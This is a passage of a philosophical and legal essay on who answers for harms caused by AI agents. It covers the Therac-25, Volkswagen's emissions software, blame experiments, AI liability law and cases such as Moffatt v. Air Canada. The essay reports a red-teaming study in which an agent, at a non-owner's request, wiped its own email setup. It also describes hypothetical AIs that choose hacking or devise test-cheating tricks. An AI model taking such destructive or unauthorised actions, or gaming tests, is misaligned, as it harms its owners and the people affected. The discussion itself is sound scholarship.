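Goetze might answer that the boundary is vague rather than unknown, so no investigation could settle it. The gravy case may be like this, since there may be no exact fact about how much of a child's temper belongs to the parents. Even then, neither paper directly explains why a vague boundary should lead to a duty rather than an excuse. *Mind the Gap* comes closest when it says that people who suffer harm often need care and support, and that it makes us uneasy if nobody responds. This is a good reason for someone to step forward, and a person's connection to the harm helps determine who should, but it could do so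 just as well if the connection were perfectly clear.

### Who should make amends, and for whom that is enough

Goetze also needs to defend the emphasis on computing professionals, since their employer makes the profit and usually decides what to release. Goetze argues that professionals are best placed to anticipate and correct harms, but allows exceptions, such as when a senior leader insists on using an untested system despite warnings from technical staff. But being able to fix a fault is different from owing compensation for it. An engineer at the clinic's vendor may know how to make the agent handle sentences containing "if", but may lack the power to delay a release and the money to pay a patient.

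Goetze criticises earlier proposals for professional standards on similar grounds, saying that the only reason they give for professionals to bear the burden is that professionals are well placed to act. Goetze uses the idea of entanglement to provide a further reason. The idea could also apply to the firm, because Goetze recognises that groups can be vicariously responsible. Neither paper discusses whether profiting from a system makes a firm's duty stronger than its engineers'. It plausibly does when the firm saves money from a risk that other people bear.

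A patient may accept the apology and the money and still want someone to blame. Goetze acknowledges that blaming people can bring emotional relief, let wrongdoers know they behaved badly and push them to do better. Taking responsibility can serve some of these purposes, particularly if the vendor fixes the defect. But it can't give the patient someone to blame when no one did wrong, and Goetze offers no evidence about whether victims find repair sufficient.

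Kiener responds to this more directly. Once people have a fair and workable practice of answering to one another for harm, he sees no further need for blame unless their answers reveal a fault. He is right to put the explanation first, because if the manager apologised and paid before anyone had looked into how he set up the agent, the patient could reasonably suspect him of buying her silence. But Kiener too gives no evidence that victims would be satisfied. Some probably wouldn't be, and we could sympathise with their anger without agreeing that an innocent manager deserves it.

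### Kiener's alternative

Kiener calls answerability without fault "strict moral answerability". In *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), he offers it as the solution to a puzzle about Williams's driver. Philosophers such as David Shoemaker hold that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, so they conclude that the driver is not answerable for the accident.

Kiener argues that the driver would show disrespect, and further harm the family, if he dismissed the child's death as bad luck. He should instead acknowledge his part, say what precautions he took and assure the family that he takes the child's rights seriously. Sometimes he should also apologize. Someone might object that this makes the driver responsible only for how he behaves afterwards, not for the accident. Kiener replies that anyone who still sees a responsibility gap must explain why we need more than this.

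On this view, the clinic's manager is answerable because he contributed to a harm that his job required him to guard against. His answerability doesn't depend on how much he cares about being a manager, or on whether anyone can say where his agency ends. The patient's choice of words also contributed to the harm, but she is not answerable because she had no duty to protect herself against the clinic's software.

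Kiener's view offers the patient less than Goetze's, however, because the manager can give her an answer without offering money or changing the booking system. We can get closer to Goetze's list by extending Kiener's use of Gardner. The manager had a reason to protect the patient's sight, and he can no longer do so. The next best thing surely includes helping her live with the loss and preventing similar losses, as well as explaining himself. So he has a reason to make amends that doesn't depend on entanglement, though this reasoning doesn't determine how much he should pay.

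Kiener better explains why the manager owes the patient something, and Goetze better describes what she needs. Enoch's idea helps with a practical problem that Kiener raises for his own view. When many people are answerable, nobody can question all of them, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. Kiener suggests that one of them can solve this by declaring that they take responsibility, which lets others hold that person to account fairly. On Kiener's view, the person who makes the declaration was already answerable, so his proposal avoids the objection to Enoch that a declaration can't create responsibility from nothing.

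The clinic's manager could therefore tell the patient to bring all her questions to him. He can explain why he bought the agent and how his staff reviewed its work. He would need the vendor's help to explain why the agent misread her message, and it would be his job to get that help.

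## How responsibility is divided among developer, deployer and user

When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to determine who is responsible for it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. If a clinic's manager offers to answer all of a patient's questions, the patient has one person to write to instead of three. But the manager can't apologise on behalf of the vendor who built the scheduling agent or the receptionist who was supposed to monitor it.

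### Many hands and the Therac-25

The classic example in computing is the Therac-25, the radiation machine whose operator had learned to ignore its error messages. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) dates the machine's six known overdoses to between June 1985 and January 1987. They contributed to the deaths of three patients. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causes included programming errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims about the machine's reliability, a bad interface and a failure to investigate accident reports properly. Many people contributed to these failings, and any one failing might have killed nobody without the others, so Leveson and Turner found it hard to blame a single person. Investigators of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 found a similar mixture of design errors, human errors, poor training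 and organisational culture.

At the time, it was hard even to tell that the machine was at fault. In December 1985, a woman at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, developed parallel red stripes on her hip after a treatment. Leveson and Turner report that the hospital kept treating her and that nobody acknowledged a malfunction until the later accidents were understood. A hospital with one strange injury has much less evidence than a manufacturer that can compare reports from several hospitals.

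Most earlier accounts of the Therac-25 accidents blamed only a software error, which Leveson and Turner consider misleading and even dangerous. The Therac-20 contained one of the same errors, but it also had hardware interlocks, physical safeguards that limited the damage. So the programmer's mistake was not enough to make the Therac-25 deadly, and the people who decided it could do without such safeguards also contributed. Other decisions made the machine more convenient but less safe, such as not making operators re-enter a patient's prescription after a mistake.

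Not everyone involved was equally responsible for the Therac-25 overdoses. A published abstract of Leveson and Turner's article attributes them mainly to software errors and the manufacturer's poor engineering practice, though operators sometimes made mistakes. The machine's users discovered the problems, and the manufacturer was slow to respond. We may not be able to name a single culprit, but the manufacturer fairly clearly behaved worse than the operators.

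### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In the 1990s, Helen Nissenbaum argued that people were answering less and less for the harm that computers did. She called what was disappearing "accountability", which in her sense is close to answerability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the four barriers she identified, and the clinic's patient could meet all of them:

1. Many hands. The vendor can point to the manager's settings, the manager to the vendor's software, and the receptionist to both.
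2. Bugs. The vendor can say that all large programs contain errors, so nobody needs to answer for this one.
3. The computer as scapegoat. The manager can tell the patient that the computer moved her appointment.
4. Ownership without liability. The vendor can keep its rights over the software while its licence disclaims responsibility for how well the software works.

Complex software will always contain another bug, as the vendor's excuse assumes and Leveson and Turner also think. But anyone who knows this has a reason to put a safeguard between the bugs and the patients, as the Therac-20's builders did with interlocks. The clinic's equivalent would be to hold every change to an urgent appointment until a person approved it. The vendor may have a good excuse for missing this error, but a much weaker one for selling an agent without any such safeguard.

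The vendor also can't use the licence as an excuse to refuse the patient an explanation. She never accepted its terms, even if the manager did when he bought the agent.

In Nissenbaum's view, people trying to establish liability seek someone to pay compensation, and once they find one party, the others need not worry. Accountability applies to everyone connected with the outcome, and it also covers smaller malfunctions that only waste people's time or inconvenience them. If the patient had not lost her sight during the nineteen days, she would have had little to claim for, but the vendor and the manager would still have had to explain why an urgent patient waited so long.

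### Technological moral action

In 2005, Johnson and Powers called the combined action of a user, a system designer and a computer system "technological moral action". By "designer" they mean everyone who develops, programs and tests the system. They distinguish causal, moral and role responsibility, which sometimes overlap. They draw on Hart's account but think it has misled people into looking only at what humans freely and intentionally did. They write that assigning more responsibility to people who act with technology "requires coming to grips with the behavior of the technology" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

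We can't tell how much the receptionist is to blame until we know what the software did. If the screen displayed the patient's own words beside the agent's move, a receptionist who glanced at it had a fair chance of noticing the mistake. Suppose instead that it displayed only "patient cancelled, rebooked". The receptionist could have had the same duty and intentions and glanced at the screen in the same way, but it would be harsh to blame them for believing the false information it gave them.

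### The Volkswagen emissions software

Johnson later developed a similar analysis with Verdicchio, using a real fraud as their example. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that could detect emissions tests. The software turned on the cars' emission controls during a test and turned them off in ordinary driving, when emissions rose to as much as forty times the legal limit.

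Johnson and Verdicchio call the agency behind the fraud "triadic" because it had three parts. The company's top managers wanted cars that performed well and passed the test, the engineers wrote software to do both, and the software did what no person could have done by hand in every car. Johnson and Verdicchio call the managers "users" because they commissioned the software for their own purposes, so they were deployers in the sense used here.

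The managers reportedly said that the engineers had decided on the trick by themselves. Johnson and Verdicchio point out that the managers had set the goals and created a culture in which engineers were afraid to admit they couldn't meet them. So even if the managers never knew about the software, they bore some responsibility for it.

They then imagine that Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an advanced AI, which devises the same trick. They argue that the AI would be a cause of the fraud but could be neither malicious nor negligent, because it would have no intentions. We would have to ask whether the managers had told the AI's builders that its solutions must be legal, and whether the builders had asked how the company would use it. No matter how far the machine's behaviour was from the human decisions, we could trace it back to someone who delegated the task.

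They keep responsibility with people because those who believe they are responsible tend to behave more responsibly. Johnson gave a similar practical reason in her reply to Matthias and Sparrow.

Volkswagen's actual emissions fraud is easier to judge than the clinic case, because somebody at the company wanted to deceive the testers. The clinic case is closer to the imagined version, in which an executive demands a passing result and doesn't ask how the AI will get it. A manager who asks an agent for a full appointment diary without saying which patients can't wait is a little like that executive.

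### Why responsibility is not a fixed sum

The philosopher John Ladd, quoted in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that one person being responsible does not mean that others are not. On his view, a vendor's greater responsibility does not necessarily make the manager less responsible.

Donald Gotterbarn, who writes on the ethics of computing, describes a fatal accident involving an X-ray device. A programmer wrote software that moved the device up and down a pole to whatever height the technician chose. The programmer never considered that somebody might be in the way. A technician set the device to the height of the table without realising that a patient was still underneath, and it crushed the patient.

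Suppose that the programmer and the technician were both careless, and that either could have saved the patient by taking more care. Each can be fully responsible for the death, because each is responsible on account of their own conduct. The programmer overlooked an obvious danger, and the technician's failure to look at the table doesn't make it any less obvious. It would be odd to give each of them half the blame, because a third careless person would then reduce the programmer's share to a third, and people could become less blameworthy by working with careless colleagues.

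Compensation is different because a loss is a specific amount. If the patient's family lost $90,000 in income and the hospital and the manufacturer each paid them $90,000, the family would be compensated twice for the same loss. The payments have to add up to the loss, even where the law lets the victim collect the whole amount from one party.

This does not imply that everyone involved is fully responsible, since some people contribute very little or do nothing wrong. One person's conduct can also reduce another's blame by changing what the other had reason to do, as when the vendor lied to the clinic's manager about the error rate. But the lie would not have excused the manager if he had known about it.

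### The vendor, the manager and the receptionist

Suppose all three parties in the clinic case behaved badly. The vendor knew from its tests that the agent had trouble with sentences containing "if", and told nobody. The manager turned off the setting that held urgent changes for approval, because it slowed things down. The receptionist had half an hour set aside to check the morning's moves, but spent it chatting.

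If any one of them had done what they should have, the patient would probably have kept her appointment. All three are therefore to blame for her injury, though not equally. The vendor's silence seems worst, since it was deliberate and endangered the patients of every clinic that used the agent. The receptionist's lapse lasted only half an hour. We can rank their conduct this way without dividing a total amount of blame among them.

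The patient can also ask each of them for an explanation that the others can't give. The vendor can explain why it kept quiet, the manager why he turned the setting off, and the receptionist what they were doing that morning. She may want all three to apologise, and an apology from the manager doesn't lessen the vendor's obligation to make one.

Suppose that her care and lost earnings come to $90,000. We can't work out from the ranking how to divide this bill. We might charge the vendor $60,000, the clinic $30,000, and nothing to the receptionist, who made no profit from the agent and could least afford to pay. If the vendor then went bankrupt, it might be fairer for the clinic to pay the full $90,000 than for the patient to go without. The clinic's bill would triple, but the manager would be no more to blame.

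How much the vendor should have done also depends on the use for which it sold the agent. Kirsten Martin, who works on business ethics, argues that a company that sells a system for a particular context is responsible for the ethical implications of its use there, because the company knows the design and could have changed it. A vendor that advertises its agent to eye clinics should test it on messages about failing sight. If the vendor had sold the agent for booking haircuts and the manager had adapted it for the clinic, much of that duty would have passed to him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Martin's view leaves open what companies owe when people use their products in other contexts. For example, few people would say that phone manufacturers should have expected their phones to be used in roadside bombs.

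In the careful version of the case, none of the three is to blame, but they still have preventive work to divide. In papers after his one with Sanders, Floridi discusses harms that result from several people's morally neutral actions. He suggests starting from the person harmed, identifying who contributed causally, and changing how they behave to prevent a repeat. The vendor could retrain the agent, the manager could widen the review, and the receptionist could suggest a clearer screen. This is sensible advice about prevention, but it doesn't cover what anyone owes the patient who has already lost her sight.

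### Experiments on blame for people and machines

Ordinary people's judgements don't always follow this reasoning. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in the UK and the US about a fictional case in which a user and an AI system contribute to the hacking of bank accounts. Participants rated each party separately, from 0 to 100, on how far it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could foresee the result. The parties' ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total.

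In the basic story, the user tells the AI to make money, and the AI chooses to do it by hacking. Fifty participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and the user's at 45. In two further studies with about 160 people each, Carro and Lagnado varied who made which choices.

| Version of the story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI carries it out | 87 | 47 |
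| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hacking, human carries it out | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

Participants put most of the blame on whoever chose the crime, except when a human obeyed an AI's order. In that case, they blamed the human more than the AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less able than a human to refuse an instruction. That would be a reasonable basis for the difference, since a person told to rob a bank can usually refuse.

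More surprisingly, the user received 49 even when the AI chose both the goal and the means. Perhaps some participants thought that people bear some responsibility for whatever their AI does, which would be a kind of vicarious responsibility. But they may instead have suspected the user of being careless, and the ratings don't show which explanation is right.

Another study, with about 160 people, added a developer. In one version, the developer had found in testing that the AI could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had never run the tests. Participants judged the developer about the same in both versions, although knowingly releasing a dangerous system seems worse. Adding the developer hardly changed the AI's ratings but lowered the user's, especially when the user had only asked for money.

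The last study described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, the user's average blame fell from 50 to 28. This looks like the mistake of treating blame as a fixed sum, since the user had done the same thing in both versions. However, Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups for different studies, and their average ages were about 38 and 45, so differences between the groups may explain some of the drop.

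### Where the machine's share goes

In the mock-juror experiment in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, 199 American participants each read two of four stories in which generative AI contributed to an accidental harm. For each story, they divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company deploying it and the AI itself. Of the 190 participants who passed a check on their reading, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the 100% again among the other three.

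One participant first assigned 10% of the responsibility to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. With the AI excluded, the participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user, so the deployer's share fell. If the deployer had taken over the AI's share, the split would have been 10%, 55% and 35%. If the three had kept their relative proportions, it would have been about 12%, 47% and 41%.

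Of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) shifted some of its share to the user or the victim, compared with a baseline in which the deployer takes over that whole share. Compared with a baseline of constant proportions, 26 of 95 responses (27%) did so.

The 73% is alarming only if the deployer ought to take over the machine's fault. The researchers do not commit to that view, and they wrote two of the four stories so that the deployer did not contribute to the harm. The 27% is better evidence that people shift blame onto users and victims, but no comparison group divided the fault a second time without hearing the announcement, so some participants may just have changed their minds. The clinic's patient would still have reason to worry, because a juror who first blamed the scheduling agent might decide, once that was impossible, that the patient should have worded her message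 more clearly.

In the final stage, some participants learned of legal rules under which a small change in the fault percentages could determine how much the victim could collect. Only 10 of 258 responses from people who had learned of such a rule crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 from those who had not. Most participants apparently judged fault without adjusting it to get the victim more money.

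Earlier findings are mixed on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. The same paper cites one study in which people blamed an automated car less than its human driver when both made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. It also cites work by Gabriel Lima and colleagues, whose respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more. These respondents seem to have judged responsibility and payment separately.

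### From blaming to deserving blame

Such experiments are most useful for predicting whom people will blame. Carro and Lagnado note that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, so people's intuitions about blame could affect court decisions. These intuitions also matter to anyone who designs a job like the receptionist's, where the nearest person may become a moral crumple zone.

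Experiments can also reveal judgements that we shouldn't trust. If people blame a user less only because someone has described the AI as two parts, then at least one of their ratings is wrong, since nothing about the user's conduct or knowledge has changed. The experiment can't show which one, so we also need an argument about what the user should have done.

For the same reason, an average blame rating of 50 does not show that a user deserves moderate blame. Someone who agrees with Tigard that our practices determine who is responsible might give the ratings more weight. But in real life, holding someone responsible usually involves asking them for an explanation and listening to it, whereas the participants judged characters in a short story who could not reply.

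### Owner, triggering user or organisation

Researchers have recently met the same problem with working agents. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to find weaknesses in AI agents that had email accounts and could run commands on their own virtual machines. In one case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own email setup instead, after the researcher had approved this plan twice. The owner had to reinstall it, and the secret was still in the online mailbox.

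Shapira and colleagues ask, but don't answer, who should be responsible for an agent's action. They list the agent's owner, the user who triggered the action, the organisation that deployed the agent, and possibly the developers of its software framework and the company that supplied the language model.

The question of who is responsible may not need a single answer. The researcher can explain why she approved a drastic step on someone else's system, the owner why strangers could give the agent orders, and the framework's developers why it could run almost any command. The case also adds a role that the vendor, the manager and the receptionist don't fill, that of an outsider who can set off an agent's actions just by writing to it. The clinic's patient did this too, but she was only describing her symptoms and may not have known that software would read her message, whereas the researcher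 knew that she was talking to an agent and that it was about to reset the account.

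## Vicarious and strict liability in law

The legal rule closest to vicarious moral responsibility is employers' vicarious liability for wrongs their staff commit. If the rule covered software, even a careful clinic would owe compensation to a patient harmed by a mistake its scheduling software made.

### How an employer becomes liable

An employer usually has to pay for an injury under three conditions:

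1. The person who caused it was an employee, or worked in a relationship that courts treat in the same way.
2. The employee committed a tort, meaning a civil wrong such as negligence.
3. The tort was sufficiently connected with the job.

Courts have interpreted the connection with the job broadly. Glavaničová and Pascucci collect cases in which employers were held liable. In one, a lorry driver caused an explosion by throwing away a lighted match while delivering petrol. In another, a railway porter pulled a passenger out of a carriage, mistakenly believing the passenger was on the wrong train. In a third, an employee had an accident while driving an uninsured car on company business, although the company had forbidden staff to use their own cars. More recently, courts have held employers liable even for deliberate abuse by staff.

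If a human clerk at the clinic had carelessly mistaken the patient's message for a cancellation, all three conditions would probably hold. Like the porter, the clerk would have been trying to do the job but doing it badly. The clinic would have to pay damages even if the manager had chosen, trained and supervised the clerk well. German law, by contrast, presumes that the employer was at fault but lets the employer avoid liability by proving otherwise.

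### Whether the reasons for the rule apply to software

Courts once justified vicarious liability by employers' control over how their staff worked, but this reason fits specialists such as pilots poorly. It applies only partly to software, since the clinic's manager could limit the agent but did not direct each action. Morally, his control is mainly a reason to hold him responsible for his own conduct, so it gives no reason to hold him responsible if he used that control properly.

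A better argument is that a business should bear the losses caused by risks it creates for its own purposes. The Supreme Court of Canada relied on this idea in *Bazley v Curry*, a 1999 case about abuse by an employee of a children's home. The argument applies easily to the clinic, which introduced the agent to fill slots and save phone calls. It is a moral argument because it seems unfair to keep the gains from a risk and leave someone else with the losses. Patients may also gain if the agent makes fewer mistakes than a clerk, but the woman who lost her sight was still harmed by an improvement that mostly helped other people.

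Critics object that this argument can't explain why an employee must have committed a tort before the employer has to pay, or why employers usually aren't liable for independent contractors. These are serious faults in a theory of employers' liability, but they matter less for software, where the argument is useful because it doesn't require an employee to have done wrong.

Another reason to hold employers liable is that they can usually pay more than their staff. This is a policy reason, since having money doesn't make anyone responsible for an injury. The scheduling agent has no money, so the patient needs another source of compensation even more than a clerk's victim would. But the vendor may be richer than the clinic, in which case this reason favors holding the vendor liable instead. Glavaničová and Pascucci mention the worry that a burglar could appeal to the victim's wealth in a similar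 way.

Deterrence, the effect of liability on future conduct, is another policy reason for it. Employers who already take care can still decide how much of a risky activity to carry on, and liability gives them a reason to consider the injuries that care doesn't prevent. Suppose each injured patient loses $90,000. If no one reviews an agent's work and it harms five patients a year, the clinic would owe $450,000. A review that prevented four of those injuries would reduce this to $90,000, and the clinic would then have to consider whether the agent was worth that much. This reasoning applies well to software, except that only the vendor can repair the agent, so the vendor needs an incentive too.

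### A program commits no tort

The main obstacle to applying vicarious liability to computer programs is the requirement that the employee committed a tort. Negligence is a failure to take the care one owes somebody, and a program has no legal duties. It can't be an employee either. Powell reports in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, a computer program can't be a principal or an agent, and counts instead as an instrumentality of the person who uses it. Feinberg's distinction between fault and liability doesn't help if nobody was at fault.

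Vicarious liability still applies to negligence by the people who build and use the software. If the receptionist chatted during the time set aside for checking, the clinic might have to pay for the receptionist's negligence. If an engineer at the vendor ignored a failed test, the vendor might have to pay, but the clinic usually would not, because the vendor is an independent business. In the careful version of the case, however, no person was negligent, so the patient would have no vicarious liability claim.

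It is hard to justify to her why she might not be entitled to compensation for the software's misreading when she would have been for the same misreading by a careless clerk. The difference could also distort the clinic's choices. If the clinic paid compensation for its clerks' negligence but never for its software's errors, it could save money by installing an agent that injured more people, provided nobody could prove that the choice was careless.

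The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose booking by hand harms three patients a year and the reviewed agent harms one. If the clinic must pay for every injury the agent causes, but for clerks' injuries only when they were negligent, and they were negligent in one of the three cases, each method costs it $90,000 in compensation. The clinic then has no financial reason to choose the agent, which would harm two fewer patients a year.

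A court could treat a clinic's AI agent like a human clerk by asking whether a clerk who handled the message as the agent did would have been negligent. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin make a related proposal, that the law should presume AI programs to intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, object that this language attributes human capacities to software. They acknowledge that Ayres and Balkin accept that software has no intentions and are asking which people to hold responsible. Comparing the agent with a clerk avoids the objection because it requires no claim about the agent's mind. But the clinic's liability would be vicarious in name only, because the negligent clerk is hypothetical.

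One theory of employers' liability does not apply to computer programs at all. Jason Neyers, a legal scholar, argues that employment contracts contain an implied promise by the employer to cover losses that employees suffer in doing their work, including compensation they owe to other people. The injured person in effect takes over the employee's right to that money. Neyers can explain why the employee must be liable first, but a program has no employment contract and no losses to cover.

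### Strict liability for animals and products

Strict liability avoids the problem because it doesn't require a wrong by the thing that caused the harm. Common-law courts traditionally held keepers of wild animals strictly liable, but keepers of dogs had to pay only if they knew that the particular dog was dangerous. Many legislatures have since made dog owners pay for a first bite too. Under the older dog rule, the clinic would have to compensate the patient only if it already knew that the agent misread such messages, perhaps from an earlier complaint.

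Goetze finds the comparison with livestock especially relevant because cows move around a pasture without human direction and may wander into a neighbour's field. But cows have no designer, whereas the clinic's vendor may be able to correct the agent in every clinic at once. Product liability rules account for this difference better.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products marketed from 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers must compensate people for injuries caused by a defective product, even if nobody was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When courts assess this, they must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop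 unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

If the clinic bought its agent in Europe after the directive took effect, the patient's main claim under it would be against the vendor. The manager would not be liable merely for deploying the agent, though he might be if he had substantially modified it. The patient could ask a court to order the vendor to disclose evidence. If the technology still made proof excessively difficult, and she had shown that a defect or a causal link was likely, the court would have to presume it. These rules address a concern sometimes raised in defense of vicarious liability, that an individual can rarely prove what went wrong inside a large company.

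The patient would still need to show a defect, and it is unclear whether one harmful error in 10,000 changes is enough. A manufacturer can also generally escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The directive therefore keeps a version of the foreseeability condition, but it depends on what anyone could have known rather than what this vendor knew.

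### Acting for someone in law

Agency law deals with people who act for others, and its idea of control is weaker than the one many philosophers use. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, explains that the principal must agree to the arrangement, the agent must act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent must either agree or perform the service. A right of control can be enough, even if the principal rarely uses it. An employer that buys automated hiring services has this right if it can disable features, check results, overrule decisions or end the contract. It can have this right even if it could not have noticed a particular mistake in time.

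Some writers want the law to recognise autonomous systems as persons, which would let them be agents. Powell points out that the Restatement classifies only programs available "at present" as instrumentalities. He prefers direct recognition, but also considers letting a system control a company with no individual members. Chopra and White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, also argue for legal personhood. They compare liability rules that treat artificial agents as instruments with rules that treat them as actors or agents.

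Legal personhood for software could remove the main obstacle to vicarious liability, since a legal person can owe duties and commit torts. But it might leave a patient harmed by a clinic's software worse off. The clinic could try to avoid liability by arguing that the software was an independent contractor, and the software might have no money to pay damages. A legislature could require the software to carry insurance, but it could instead require the clinic or the vendor to do so without creating a new legal person.

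Desai and Riedl similarly complain that legal personhood for software could create liability shields and erode accountability. They use agency law only as an analogy, to identify problems that engineers should prevent. Programs usually communicate through an API, a fixed set of requests that one program accepts from another. The clinic's diary, for example, could reject any request to move an urgent appointment unless a member of staff had approved it. A clerk can ignore an instruction, but the agent could get past this check only if the check itself were faulty.

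They also recommend using agency law's duties of loyalty in training AI agents, and note that third parties get too little attention in computer science's theory of agents. The second point is useful here because the clinic's patient was a third party to the arrangement between the manager and his agent. These proposals could prevent injuries like hers, but when they fail, someone would still have to decide who pays.

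### The plea that the system acted by itself

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned an airline's liability for what its chatbot told a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him that a passenger could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A linked page on the same website said that the policy did not apply after travel. Air Canada refused a refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

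The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website", which is close to Johnson's view of software as part of what people do. The airline's liability was direct rather than vicarious, because the tribunal found that Air Canada itself had committed negligent misrepresentation by failing to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

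The decision gives little indication of how the law would treat a company that took great care. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot and didn't explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. The tribunal could therefore find the airline careless without examining how the chatbot was built or tested.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, the plaintiff sued the vendor of hiring software rather than the employers that used it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed part of the case to continue on the theory that the company, rather than its software, was the employers' agent. American laws against job discrimination define "employer" to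 include an employer's agents, so Workday could be liable in its own right.

Lin found nothing in those laws that distinguished delegating a task to software from delegating it to a person. She also described a legal gap much like the philosophers' responsibility gap. Suppose a vendor knows that its tool rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, but the employers don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employers could not be liable for intentional discrimination unless they knew. If the vendor could not be liable either, it seemed nobody would be.

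This is a strong argument for holding a dishonest vendor liable, but it does not show that Workday discriminated, because Lin had to assume at that stage that Mobley's factual allegations were true. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants to join an age discrimination claim. In June 2026 she let claims under California law and a disability claim proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday denies the allegations and says its tools do not make hiring decisions.

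On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and not to let applicants sue as a class. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that recruiters at each employer chose whom to reject, so a court could decide whether Workday acted as an employer's agent only job by job. Workday also says that most of those who joined have no evidence that its AI features ever scored or screened them. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday is right that its software left the decisions to other people, it has a much better defence than Air Canada, which treated its chatbot as separate from the company.

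California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability or other people's share of the fault, so the law does not make them automatically liable. In California, the clinic's manager could not defend himself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but he could say that the vendor had misled him about the agent's error rate. Since software is not a legal person, a jury that wanted to give it part of the fault would face the same problem as the mock jurors who had to reassign its share.

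Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet* reports that the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The Act would thus go further than California's AB 316, which leaves developers some room to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model did.

### Whether law can fill the responsibility gap

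The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in a 2007 paper, *Robots and Responsibility from a Legal Perspective*, that legal theory is a good starting point for a practical ethics of robots. Product liability already applies to much of the harm machines do, without anyone having to decide whether a machine is a moral agent. Asaro was more worried about existing rules in a 2016 paper on autonomous agents, because the people who make and deploy such systems may be unable to predict their behaviour. Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini also look to liability without fault when nobody could have controlled what a learning machine did.

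Goetze accepts that strict liability may be good public policy but thinks it solves the wrong problem. Strict liability has no counterpart to praise, so it can't explain when developers deserve credit for what their systems do well. Laws also vary between countries and may be unjust. And we can know that someone is strictly liable without knowing how to treat that person or whether to blame them.

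The objection about praise is the weakest of these, since a theory of who should repair harm need not also cover who deserves credit. The variation between laws is a better objection. If two equally careful vendors sell the same agent, one in Europe and one in a country without strict liability for software, only the first may have to pay for an injury. It would be strange if that made the first vendor more blameworthy.

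Someone who takes Asaro's side can accept this and still say that law helps determine what people morally owe. The legal theorist Peter Cane thinks it is a mistake to use vicarious liability to illustrate a gap between law and morality, because people also answer for others in ordinary moral life. The argument that a business should pay for the risks it creates appeals to fairness, and would have some force even if no court required payment. Law can then settle what fairness leaves vague, such as how much the clinic owes and how much it can recover from the vendor. Once a reasonably just law has settled this, refusing to pay would be morally wrong, even if nobody was to blame for the injury.

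But a victim can be paid without getting an explanation. Moffatt won, but the tribunal didn't explain why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. Strict liability could make this more common, because claimants who don't have to prove carelessness may have less reason to investigate it.
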